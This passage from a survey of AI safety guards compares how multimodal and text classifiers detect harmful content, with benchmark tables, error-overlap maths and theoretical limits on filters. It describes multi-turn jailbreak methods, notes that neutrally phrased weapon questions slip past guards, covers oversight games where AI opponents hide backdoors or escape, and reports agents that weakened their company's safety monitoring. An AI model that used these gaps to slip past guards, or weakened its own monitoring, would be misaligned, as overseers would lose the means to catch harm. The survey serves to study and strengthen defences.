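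Few datasets contained such conversations, so the team generated them automatically. A language model wrote 348 harmful goals, and a vision-language model played an attacker who pursued each goal over several turns. The attacker could start vaguely and become more specific, split the goal into harmless-looking questions, or replace a sensitive word with a picture. GPT-4o scored the accumulated harm in the replies from 1 to 5, and a search program used the scores to choose which lines of attack to continue.

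This produced 756 unsafe conversations. The pictures contributed to the harm. When the team removed them and had the chatbot answer again, the number of turns scored 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411. The team then added 2,000 ordinary conversations from an existing collection and 1,728 edited copies, some with the harmful replies rewritten to be safe.

LLaVAShield, a 7-billion-parameter guard, was trained on 4,045 of these conversations. It gives separate verdicts on the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, each based on the whole conversation. The table shows results on 330 test conversations, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

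| Model | Unsafe users caught, of 170 | Unsafe chatbot sides caught, of 129 | F1, users | F1, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield (7B) | 156 | 113 | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 103 | 83 | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 13 | 22 | 14.2% | 28.2% |

Llama Guard 4 may have done so badly partly because its usual prompt has it judge only the last message, while this test covers the whole conversation.

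The test is a weak measure of false alarms. Almost every model that flagged any users had a precision of 94% or more, so the harmless conversations were probably easy to recognize. They also came from a different source than the unsafe ones, so LLaVAShield could have learned to recognize the automated attacker's style. One check suggests that it learned more than the style. For 50 unsafe conversations, Huang and colleagues deleted the violated rules from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. LLaVAShield flagged none of these conversations, while GPT-5-mini still flagged the user in 30% of them and the chatbot in 34%. However, LLaVAShield's training data included the same kind of edit.

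### Unsafe reasoning before a harmless answer

Some chatbots show users the reasoning behind an answer. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose reasoning explains how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box, while its final answer recommends calling a professional. A guard that checks only the request and the answer can miss the instructions. A text-only guard can read them but may be unable to identify what kind of box the picture shows.

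GuardTrace-VL has 3 billion parameters and checks the request, picture, reasoning and answer together. To make its training data, its developers had three open models respond to harmful requests, many disguised with known jailbreak methods. Three other vision-language models then labelled each response as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed. Experts also checked every label in the 2,000-item test set.

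| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GuardTrace-VL (3B) | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 79.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 74.3% |

Newer models have replaced GPT-5, but the result still shows that a small guard can outperform a leading general model on a task the guard was trained for.

The comparison is less fair to the other guards. About a quarter of the items the test counts as unsafe are labeled only "potentially harmful", so a guard that flagged every "harmful" item and nothing else would score only 85%. GPT-5 got instructions explaining the three levels, while guards like Llama Guard 4 used their own fixed prompts. The averages also don't show how often each model caught harm that appeared only in the reasoning.

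Access to the picture helped only modestly. Xiang and colleagues gave ReasoningShield, a text-only guard trained on reasoning, captions in place of the pictures. On the jailbreak-image part of the test, it scored 88.9%, compared with 92.4% for GuardTrace-VL and 87.6% for GPT-5. Training on reasoning therefore seems to account for much of GuardTrace-VL's advantage.

### Are replies harder to judge than requests?

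Ant Group's team tested guards separately on the requests and replies in the LLaVAShield dataset. *SingGuard*, the team's paper, reports that weaker models lose 15 to 30 points of F1 between the two, but its results are less consistent than that.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, replies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 56.5% | 23.3% | −33.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | 55.5% | 22.7% | −32.8 |
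| Qwen3-VL (general, 8B) | 57.7% | 38.6% | −19.2 |
| SingGuard (8B) | 98.5% | 89.6% | −8.9 |
| LLaVAShield (7B) | 99.1% | 96.5% | −2.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 37.3% | 35.7% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (general, 4B) | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 |

Two older guards lose about 33 points, but Llama Guard 4 loses almost none because it already does badly on requests. In Huang and colleagues' own test, Llama Guard 4 did better on replies than on requests.

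GuardReasoner-VL struggles with only some replies. The same paper reports an average of 84.0% on text benchmarks for both requests and replies. The difficulty may come from long conversations with pictures, where the model has to work out what a reply contributes to a plan developed over several turns.

Replies can also be easier to judge than requests, as they were in Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, because they can clear up what an ambiguous request meant. But the guard has to judge whether the reply helps with something harmful. A guard that reacts mainly to the topic will wrongly flag a refusal of a terrible request and miss a dangerous list of steps that sounds neutral.

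PolyGuard, a text guard, may have this problem. In *PGuard*'s tests on XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions, PolyGuard wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless requests but 21.8% of the harmless replies.

### Questions that need expert knowledge

A guard may miss a dangerous question because it lacks knowledge of the subject. Alibaba's team tested for this with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP measures whether a model has knowledge that could help someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its questions cover related knowledge but leave out the most dangerous details, so researchers can share the set. WMDP's developers designed it to test models' knowledge and methods for removing that knowledge, not to test guards.

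*PGuard* instead treats the questions as unsafe requests that a guard should flag. The table compares five text-only guards' F1 scores on these questions with their scores on SOSBench, a set of hazardous requests in six scientific and medical subjects.

| Guard | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | SOSBench biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 3.6% | 24.1% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 8.5% | 46.3% | 95.1% |
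| WildGuard (7B) | 11.1% | 34.1% | 92.9% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 12.4% | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 21.0% | 73.0% | 93.5% |

If every WMDP question counts as unsafe, the guards caught only about 2% to 12% of the biology questions. This is likely because WMDP's questions look like ordinary exam questions, while SOSBench's requests are more openly harmful. The guards can evidently flag a dangerous biology request when its wording makes the purpose clear.

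Letting a WMDP question through isn't always a mistake, however. A virology student might ask the same thing, and many operators would want the chatbot to answer. The low scores suggest that an attacker who asks for weapon-making knowledge piece by piece, in neutral technical language, would probably get past these guards, but they don't show that the guards would miss a request for help with making a weapon.

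SIREN, a detector built into an 8-billion-parameter text model, reached 62.6% on WMDP biology. But it wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 19.1% of those in OR-Bench, so it may just be more likely to flag anything that sounds sensitive.

### Other languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tests safety with 100,440 pairs of pictures and questions. It began as an English set, which was translated, and people checked the translations. Each question depends on its picture, and the benchmark separates cases by whether the risk comes mainly from the picture or the text.

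Alibaba's team ran several guards on this benchmark, which covers ten languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 50.9% and LlavaGuard 27.3%, while PGuard's GRU variant on the 9-billion-parameter model reached 78.8%. These scores combine all ten languages, so they don't show how much worse a guard does outside English. Llama Guard 4 scored slightly higher here than its 47.4% average on the team's eight other image-text tests, so its problem here may be mainly with pictures.

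Text tests give clearer evidence of a language gap. *SingGuard* tests guards on WildGuardMix, an English benchmark, and PolyGuardPrompts, which has requests in 17 languages. WildGuard's F1 falls from 88.7% on WildGuardMix to 76.9% on PolyGuardPrompts. The F1 of SingGuard's 8-billion-parameter version, whose training data included translated examples, falls only from 88.8% to 88.0%, so the multilingual requests are not much harder for a guard with suitable training.

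WildGuard caught only 38.5% of the unsafe prompts in RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in 12 languages, though 97.3% of its flags were correct. Operators get little warning of this kind of failure because there are few false alarms to complain about.

Some of the misses on RTP-LX result from the guard's policy rather than a failure to understand the language. Qwen3Guard caught 35.4% of the unsafe prompts when its "controversial" label counted as safe and 83.2% when it counted as unsafe. It had therefore labeled many of the prompts it missed in the first setting "controversial". An operator should check how a guard scores the same content in English before deciding that it can't handle another language.

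### Categories that don't cover pictures

A guard can accept images without checking them for every kind of harm. OpenAI's omni-moderation service has 13 categories, but only six of them apply to images:

| Subject | Categories | Images checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3 | yes |
| Violence | 2 | yes |
| Sexual content | 1 | yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1 | no |
| Harassment | 2 | no |
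| Hate | 2 | no |
| Illicit activity | 2 | no |

The market stall request falls into this gap. Advice on procuring a weapon belongs to one of the illicit categories, which cover only text, and the text "how do I buy this" doesn't mention a weapon. The violence categories do cover images, but only those showing death, violence or injury, and a handgun lying on a table shows none of these.

The same gap affects hateful memes and photographs of drug-making instructions. The service does not check pictures for hate, so a low hate score is not evidence that a picture is free of it. Operators who need these checks have to add another guard. OpenAI also publishes accuracy figures for the 13 categories on text but not on images, so operators would have to run their own accuracy tests for the six categories that cover images.

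### Unequal protection

A guard can cover a category and still miss more harm to some groups than to others. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the model card for OpenAI's child-safety classifier shows that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

Out of every 1,000 such images tagged as Black, the classifier would therefore miss about 387, compared with 97 to 155 in the other groups. If the test is representative, the classifier is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of other children. The overall average would largely hide this difference if most images came from the other groups.

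The cause is not yet clear, but the training data may have contained too few suitable examples. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on third-party data, and that classifiers trained on other collections may perform differently. They also note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Other developers don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

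Lowering the threshold for all images would probably catch more of the missed ones, but it would also increase false flags for everyone. It would be better to improve how well the classifier separates abusive from harmless images of Black children. This requires suitable training and test data, which is hard to get because possessing abuse images is a crime in most places and only a few organizations can work with them.

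Some evidence from text moderation suggests that targeted examples help. OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model raised its average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI reports that this reduced bias "to some degree".

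### Which gaps does more training data close?

In two comparisons of models before and after training, small models missed unsafe content mainly because they lacked suitable training examples, not because they were small. LLaVA-OneVision, the 7-billion-parameter model that became LLaVAShield, caught one of the 170 unsafe users before training and 156 afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the basis of GuardTrace-VL, scored 47.7% on unsafe reasoning before training and 90.7% after supervised training on about 4,600 examples. Two further rounds of training on harder examples added only 2.4 points. Since the developers built the training and test data in similar ways, the guards may do less well against human attackers or unfamiliar styles of reasoning.

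Training also matters more than size for handling many languages. On RTP-LX's toxic prompts, the 2-billion-parameter SingGuard caught 78.7% of unsafe items, while Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model over a hundred times its size, caught 16.9%. Some of that difference must come from SingGuard having learned what counts as unsafe, but the result shows that a small guard can work across many languages.

The base model also seems to affect how well a guard handles expert subjects. Alibaba's team used the same training method to build detectors into two models of similar size, the text model Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. On WMDP biology, the stateless detector scored 7.1% with the older model and 54.6% with the newer one. The GRU variant rose from 26.2% to 49.7%, but the EMA-attention variant rose only from 21.1% to 24.5%.

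Increasing the model's size further did not reliably help. From the 9-billion-parameter model to the 122-billion-parameter one, the stateless detector's average on cybersecurity and weapons-related tests fell from 83.3% to 76.5%, while the EMA-attention variant's rose from 77.3% to 81.2%. A guard probably needs a base model that represents the subject well, but a high parameter count doesn't guarantee that.

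The clearest case for a more capable guard comes from policies that change or contain exemptions. Ant Group's team found that the 2-billion-parameter version of SingGuard lagged behind the 8-billion-parameter version most on new rules, exemptions, rare kinds of harm, and cases where reasoning had to correct a wrong first guess. The team then trained the small guard on its own answers, using the larger guard's probabilities for each next token as the target. This raised the small guard's average across four groups of benchmarks from 86.3% to 88.4%, close to the larger guard's 89.3%. But all four groups use fixed policies, so the result doesn't show whether the small guard also caught up on new rules and exemptions.

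## Can a guard hold when the system it screens is more capable?

An operator who upgrades the guarded system but keeps the same guard widens the capability gap between them. This could let harmful content through in three ways. The stronger system's output may be too subtle for the guard to interpret, the two models may make the same mistakes, or the system may act to avoid detection. Much of the evidence comes from text and from general models that check each other's answers, so it applies only indirectly to small multimodal guards.

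### One image generator, two modes

In April 2026, OpenAI tested its safety checks on two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Unlike the standard mode, the thinking mode can reason, search the web and use other tools before it draws. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke forbidden images. The thinking mode produced so few that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images. OpenAI then determined whether the prompt check or the image check would have stopped each forbidden image.

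| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image check caught | 598 (87.3% of forbidden images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes | 3,085 (99.1% of all images) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

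Both checks had lower recall in the thinking mode, and the share of forbidden images that got past both more than tripled. But the share of safe outcomes hardly changed, because the thinking mode made forbidden images less than a third as often. Per 1,000 images, the standard mode made about 220 forbidden ones, of which both checks missed 8.7, while the thinking mode made about 67, of which both missed 8.4.

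The thinking mode turns many bad requests into acceptable pictures, so the forbidden images that remain may be harder to catch. If it had avoided only images that the checks would have caught anyway, then at the standard mode's rate, 6,944 images would include about 60 that both checks miss. The actual number was 58. This selection could explain the entire fall in combined recall, though the figures don't prove that it does.

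The prompt check's recall fell the most, perhaps because the thinking mode plans the picture itself and can add material from the web, so the prompt reveals less about the result. The prompt check still caught 49 forbidden images that the image check missed, although the two checks may not fail independently.

A grader model labelled images as forbidden by consensus over ten judgements, so these recall figures exclude any forbidden image it missed. The test also repeated the same prompts, which provides less evidence than using 6,944 different ones. The size of the model behind the image check is unknown, so the test can't show how well a guard with 4 or 12 billion parameters would perform.

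OpenAI's safeguards did not let through more forbidden images when the generator was newer. In September 2026, OpenAI compared two versions of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. The safeguards let through a forbidden image for 1.09% of prompts with the Sunburst version, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better generator, because OpenAI had also improved the safeguards. The company has since released Images 2.6.

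### Output that is too subtle

Tasks with known right answers allow a cleaner test of the capability gap. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The share of wrong answers that checkers rejected, which corresponds to a guard's recall, fell substantially as the models writing the answers became stronger.

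The checkers' ability to spot wrong answers had no consistent relationship with the difficulty of the problem, so harder problems don't seem to explain the fall, even though stronger models make most of their mistakes on them. Stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot for some other reason, perhaps because the reasoning around them is more convincing. Something similar could be true of the thinking mode's images, in addition to any selection effect.

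On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking answers. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o offered little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a checker, and neither helped much. If the same holds for safety, replacing a small guard with a somewhat larger one may not be enough when the system it screens is much stronger.

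Unlike a wrong answer, harmful content can be dangerous because it is correct. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review pictures, such as infographics, that Images 2.0 had made in response to dangerous biological requests. In a few cases, the expert judged the content accurate enough that it could help a novice. A guard may recognize the subject of such a picture, but it needs expert knowledge to tell a working method from a useless one.

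OpenAI therefore blocks pictures under a special biological policy, whether or not what they show would work. It tested the check on 772 images and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but does not report the scores. A later review for misuse uses both human reviewers and advanced reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology.

A guard can also fall behind because its training examples come from older models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges, which are models that assess other models' answers. Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost accuracy when assessing stronger models' answers. On a mathematics dataset, they lost more accuracy than judges trained on stronger models' answers did when assessing weaker ones. The paper recommends retraining judges on new models' answers.

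*ExpGuard* (2026) tested a similar remedy with a text guard for specialized subjects. Its developers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that had written the harmful training answers with a 24-billion-parameter one. The guard improved on their expert-subject test but did slightly worse on public benchmarks. The developers think the public scores fell because many of those benchmarks contain answers from older or smaller models. An operator who compares guards on such benchmarks might therefore reject the one better prepared for a stronger system.

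### Is recognizing harm easier than producing it?

A guard might not need to match the system it screens, because checking something is often easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take enormous computation, but checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, a guard can recognize instructions for building a bomb without being able to write them. Small guards sometimes outperform far larger general models at recognizing harm, as the 3-billion-parameter GuardTrace-VL did against GPT-5.

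This argument works best when the harm is visible in the content, as with a handgun on a market stall or a threat in plain words. It is weaker when recognizing the harm requires the same knowledge as producing it. For example, the text guards that Alibaba's team tested on WMDP missed nearly all the biology questions, which contain no obvious sign of bad intent.

Even for simple facts, recognizing a correct answer isn't always easier for a model than producing one. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that recognition was easier only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training. The paper also cites earlier work on other tasks in which models could generate good answers but were worse at judging them.

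The advantage can also disappear when someone optimizes a system against the check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a dependable check must be accurate, require few resources and be hard to exploit through training. According to the paper, only formal domains have such checks today, for example programs that verify mathematical proofs. Human raters and AI judges become exploitable if the training pressure is strong enough.

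The paper illustrates this with a simulation that generates many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score from an imperfect checker:

gain in true quality = correlation × gain that a perfect checker would achieve

When the checker's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, selecting from 4,096 candidates achieved 50.2% of the possible gain in the simulation. The winning answer's score therefore overstated its quality by about a factor of two. Training a chatbot to get good scores from a guard would risk the same problem, since some of the improvement would come from exploiting the guard's mistakes. Using the guard only to block content creates less pressure to exploit them.

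### Mistakes that both models make

A guard adds the most protection when it catches what the guarded system gets wrong. Suppose a chatbot helps with 10% of harmful requests and a guard screening the same requests also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they share half their mistakes, 5% get past both, although each model is as accurate as before.

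Error consistency measures this overlap by comparing how often two models are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

By chance, the models in the example would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. With half their mistakes shared, they are both right 85% of the time and both wrong 5%, so the observed agreement is 90%. The error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 0 means no overlap beyond chance and 1 means all mistakes coincide.

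In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to account for models' confidence and for different wrong answers to the same question. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

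Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether free-text answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

This bias toward similar models was generally stronger in small judges. After accounting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three with 70 billion or more. A small guard might therefore be more likely to pass harmful answers from a system that makes similar mistakes. However, Goel and colleagues tested correctness, not safety, and did not show that similarity causes the bias.

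Choosing a guard from a different model family may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored answers from their own family in all four families tested. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from the same family shared more mistakes than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly fewer on another.

Shared mistakes can greatly reduce the value of additional opinions. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

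effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were equivalent to 2.89 independent ones. By the same formula, a guard and a chatbot with a correlation of 0.391 would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent checks.

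A specialized model can have the same weaknesses as a general one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared large language models with Jev, a cheaper model built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. The results aren't enough to determine why. Some of the shared errors may come from the human labels, since graders sometimes disagreed about the same work.

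### A system that acts to avoid detection

A guarded system could also work against the guard. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

Each model has a rating for each role in each game. A guard whose rating equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The important question is how much a model's rating in a particular role rises as its general ability improves.

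Suppose a guard and its opponent start with equal ratings in a game, and the operator replaces the opponent with a model whose general rating is 400 points higher. If each extra point of general rating adds 0.9 points to the opponent's rating in the game (an invented figure), that rating rises by 360 points and the guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 11%. If general ability makes no difference in the game, the chance stays at 50%.

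| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find a hidden deceiver in a group | both roles improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | find a hidden flaw in a program | both roles improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
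| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | guards improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates from lines fitted to the game results. They assume the best number of intermediate steps, with a guard at each step overseeing a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next guard. A single guard overseeing across the whole capability gap could do no better under the same assumptions. The rate for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by guessing at random.

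In Backdoor Code, stronger attacking models succeeded more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to get past the guard than those from weaker models. How much harm gets through therefore depends on both how often the system produces something harmful and how often the guard misses it. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 shows the same effect in the opposite direction.

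Engels and colleagues also expect extra capability to stop mattering beyond a certain point. In a simple counting game, models that had found the perfect strategy gained nothing from being more capable. A better image generator may likewise pose little threat to a guard that already recognizes nearly every handgun, as long as the generator has to show the gun clearly.

The games involved only text, and the opponents were ordinary models told to play a role. The guards were also general-purpose models, and a small guard trained for one task may be much better at it than its general ability suggests. The estimates are therefore a reason to test a guard against stronger systems, but they can't predict its failure rate.

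In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Monitoring can also fail without such interference, since even an accurate monitor cannot catch an incident if it is not running. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's monitors missed an incident involving its internal models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the monitors were not running on the tests that led to it.

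### What mathematics rules out

Some limits on guards are mathematical, so better training can't remove them. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved one such limit for filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a set of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model can still act on the harmful prompts.

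For these prompts, a filter's recall is practically equal to its false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the innocent prompts would catch only about 1% of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would raise both rates together, so the filter would be no better than flagging prompts at random.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it is in use.

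The required speed gap can be large. If the model can run for t steps, the proof typically covers filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. For illustration, if t is one million and ε is 0.5, the filter could take only 1,000 steps. Ball and colleagues point out that guards such as Llama Guard 4 are much smaller than the systems they protect, but parameter count is only a rough guide here because the proof concerns running time. A single-pass guard has a much tighter limit on running time than a reasoning guard of the same size.

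The theorem shows that such a model exists but does not show that any commercial chatbot behaves this way. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. It argues that the result still matters because weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts.

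Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out a fast external filter that works for every possible model. An operator needs a filter for only one model, and most harmful requests may be much easier to recognize than the ones in the proof. If the filter were as powerful as the system it guards, developers would also have to work out how to make the filter itself safe, a problem the 2025 version discusses.

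The theorem does not cover built-in detectors, because they read the model's internal activations. It therefore leaves open whether they would catch the prompts in question, though it rules this out for fast external guards.

A second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters that run for longer than the guarded system. It shows that a model can produce answers that cause harm later but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. Determining the harm in such answers can take far more computation than either the model or the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They also note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to judge, so the theorem has little bearing on a guard that looks for openly violent pictures.

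Two later papers extend these results. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) builds on the difference in computation between filters that must decide quickly and models that can reason at length before answering. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a guard, however large, can perfectly enforce only decidable policies, meaning those for which some procedure always finishes and gives the right verdict.

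For example, a rule against programs that never stop running is undecidable, so a guard that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The paper recommends writing such policies assuming that whatever enforces them will make mistakes.

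## Is it better to combine several detectors than to rely on one small guard?

A second detector helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. The most promising pair so far is a separate guard and a built-in detector. The built-in detector adds little computation, and on text, the pair's scores overlap less than those of two separate guards.

### Either can block, or both must agree

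The simplest arrangement lets either of two checks block an item. A harmful item then gets through only if both checks miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the miss rates multiply and the false positive rates nearly add up:

share missed = first miss rate × second miss rate

false positive rate = first rate + second rate − first rate × second rate

In a cascade, the application blocks an item only if both checks flag it. The false positive rates of the two checks multiply, but so do their recalls. The cascade's recall can never exceed that of its first stage, because the second stage never receives items that the first lets through.

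The table applies both arrangements to the earlier service, which receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Each guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the guards' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Either of two guards can block | 990 | 198,980 | 0.5% |
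| Both guards must agree | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

If either guard can block a request, the system catches 90 more harmful requests but wrongly flags about 99,000 more harmless ones. An operator can also catch more harmful requests by lowering the threshold of a single guard, so a second guard is worth adding only if it catches as many with fewer false flags.

### Do two detectors make the same mistakes?

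OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports separate scores for the prompt check and the image check on the same forbidden images, so its results can be used to test the first formula.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Image check missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Prompt check missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Both would miss, if independent | 2.9% (20 images) | 12.0% (56 images) |
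| Both actually missed | 3.9% (27 images) | 12.5% (58 images) |

The two checks' misses were nearly independent, with a correlation of about 0.08 in the standard mode and 0.02 in the thinking mode, far below the average of 0.391 among the nine AI judges in the previous section. This is probably because one check reads the prompt and the other examines the finished picture, whereas the judges all assessed the same material. The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because both checks may also have missed forbidden images that the grader failed to recognize. The number of pictures the second check wrongly blocks is unknown.

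Separate checks on the image and the text help less when the harm comes from the two together, because both checks can miss it. OpenAI lists a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture among its safeguards for Images 2.5. The card for that version reports only the final outcomes, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above.

False alarms overlap much more, at least between two detectors that check the same text. *PGuard* reports how often two detectors flagged roughly 28,600 answers to Alpaca's tidy instructions. PGuard, Alibaba's built-in detector, flagged 0.215% of the answers. YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter text guard that reasons before its verdict, flagged 0.144%. If these flags were independent, both detectors would flag about 0.0003% of the answers, which is less than one answer. They both flagged 0.056%, or 16 answers. A few of those may really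 be unsafe, but the rest presumably have features that trigger almost any detector.

About a quarter of PGuard's flags therefore remained after the second check. With the same overlap, requiring both guards to agree in the worked example would leave about 26,000 false flags a day, which is far more than 1,000 but still far fewer than 99,990.

### How a built-in detector works

As the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers passes a vector on to the next. PGuard copies this vector at three layers (20, 24 and 28 in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model). Alibaba's team chose these layers by first training PGuard on a larger set and checking which ones it relied on. The guarded model's weights stay fixed, and its answers don't change unless the application acts on a score.

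The three layers are not equally informative for every token, so PGuard weights them afresh each time. It multiplies each layer's vector by a learned vector to get a single number, s, and turns the three numbers into weights:

weight of layer i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3))

For example, invented numbers of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5 would give weights of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. PGuard adds the three vectors in these proportions and passes the result to small classifiers, which score each of 29 categories of harm. PGuard doesn't need to process pictures separately, because the guarded model combines them with the words before PGuard copies the vectors.

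The stateless variant scores each position from this mixture alone. The EMA-attention variant also updates its running averages with each token:

new average = α × current vector + (1 − α) × old average

α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

When λ is 10, α is about 0.095, and a token's influence falls to 37% of its initial value after ten more tokens. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of λ, so it can use both the last few words and a longer passage.

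These averages make the scores steadier. On one benchmark, about 93% of the answers that the EMA-attention variants flagged had a run of at least 50 tokens with scores above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the stateless variants. Steadiness is useful when screening answers as they stream, where a single high score can stop an answer.

### What it costs, and how accurate it is

Alibaba's team measured how much PGuard slows Qwen3.5-122B-A10B with eight requests running at a time. It reduced the number of tokens the system produced per second by at most 1.18% with the stateless variant, 1.65% with GRU and 2.26% with EMA-attention. These losses are small partly because of careful programming. In a separate series of tests on the same model, changes such as computing scores only at some tokens cut the loss with EMA-attention from 4.55% to 1.53%.

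In the earlier comparison, which used a much smaller main model, a second large guard multiplied the cost of serving by up to 2.7, while PGuard multiplied it by only 1.036 for text and 1.019 for images. A 3-billion-parameter guard would fall in between, adding roughly 30% to 50% to the arithmetic of the 122-billion-parameter model by the earlier estimate.

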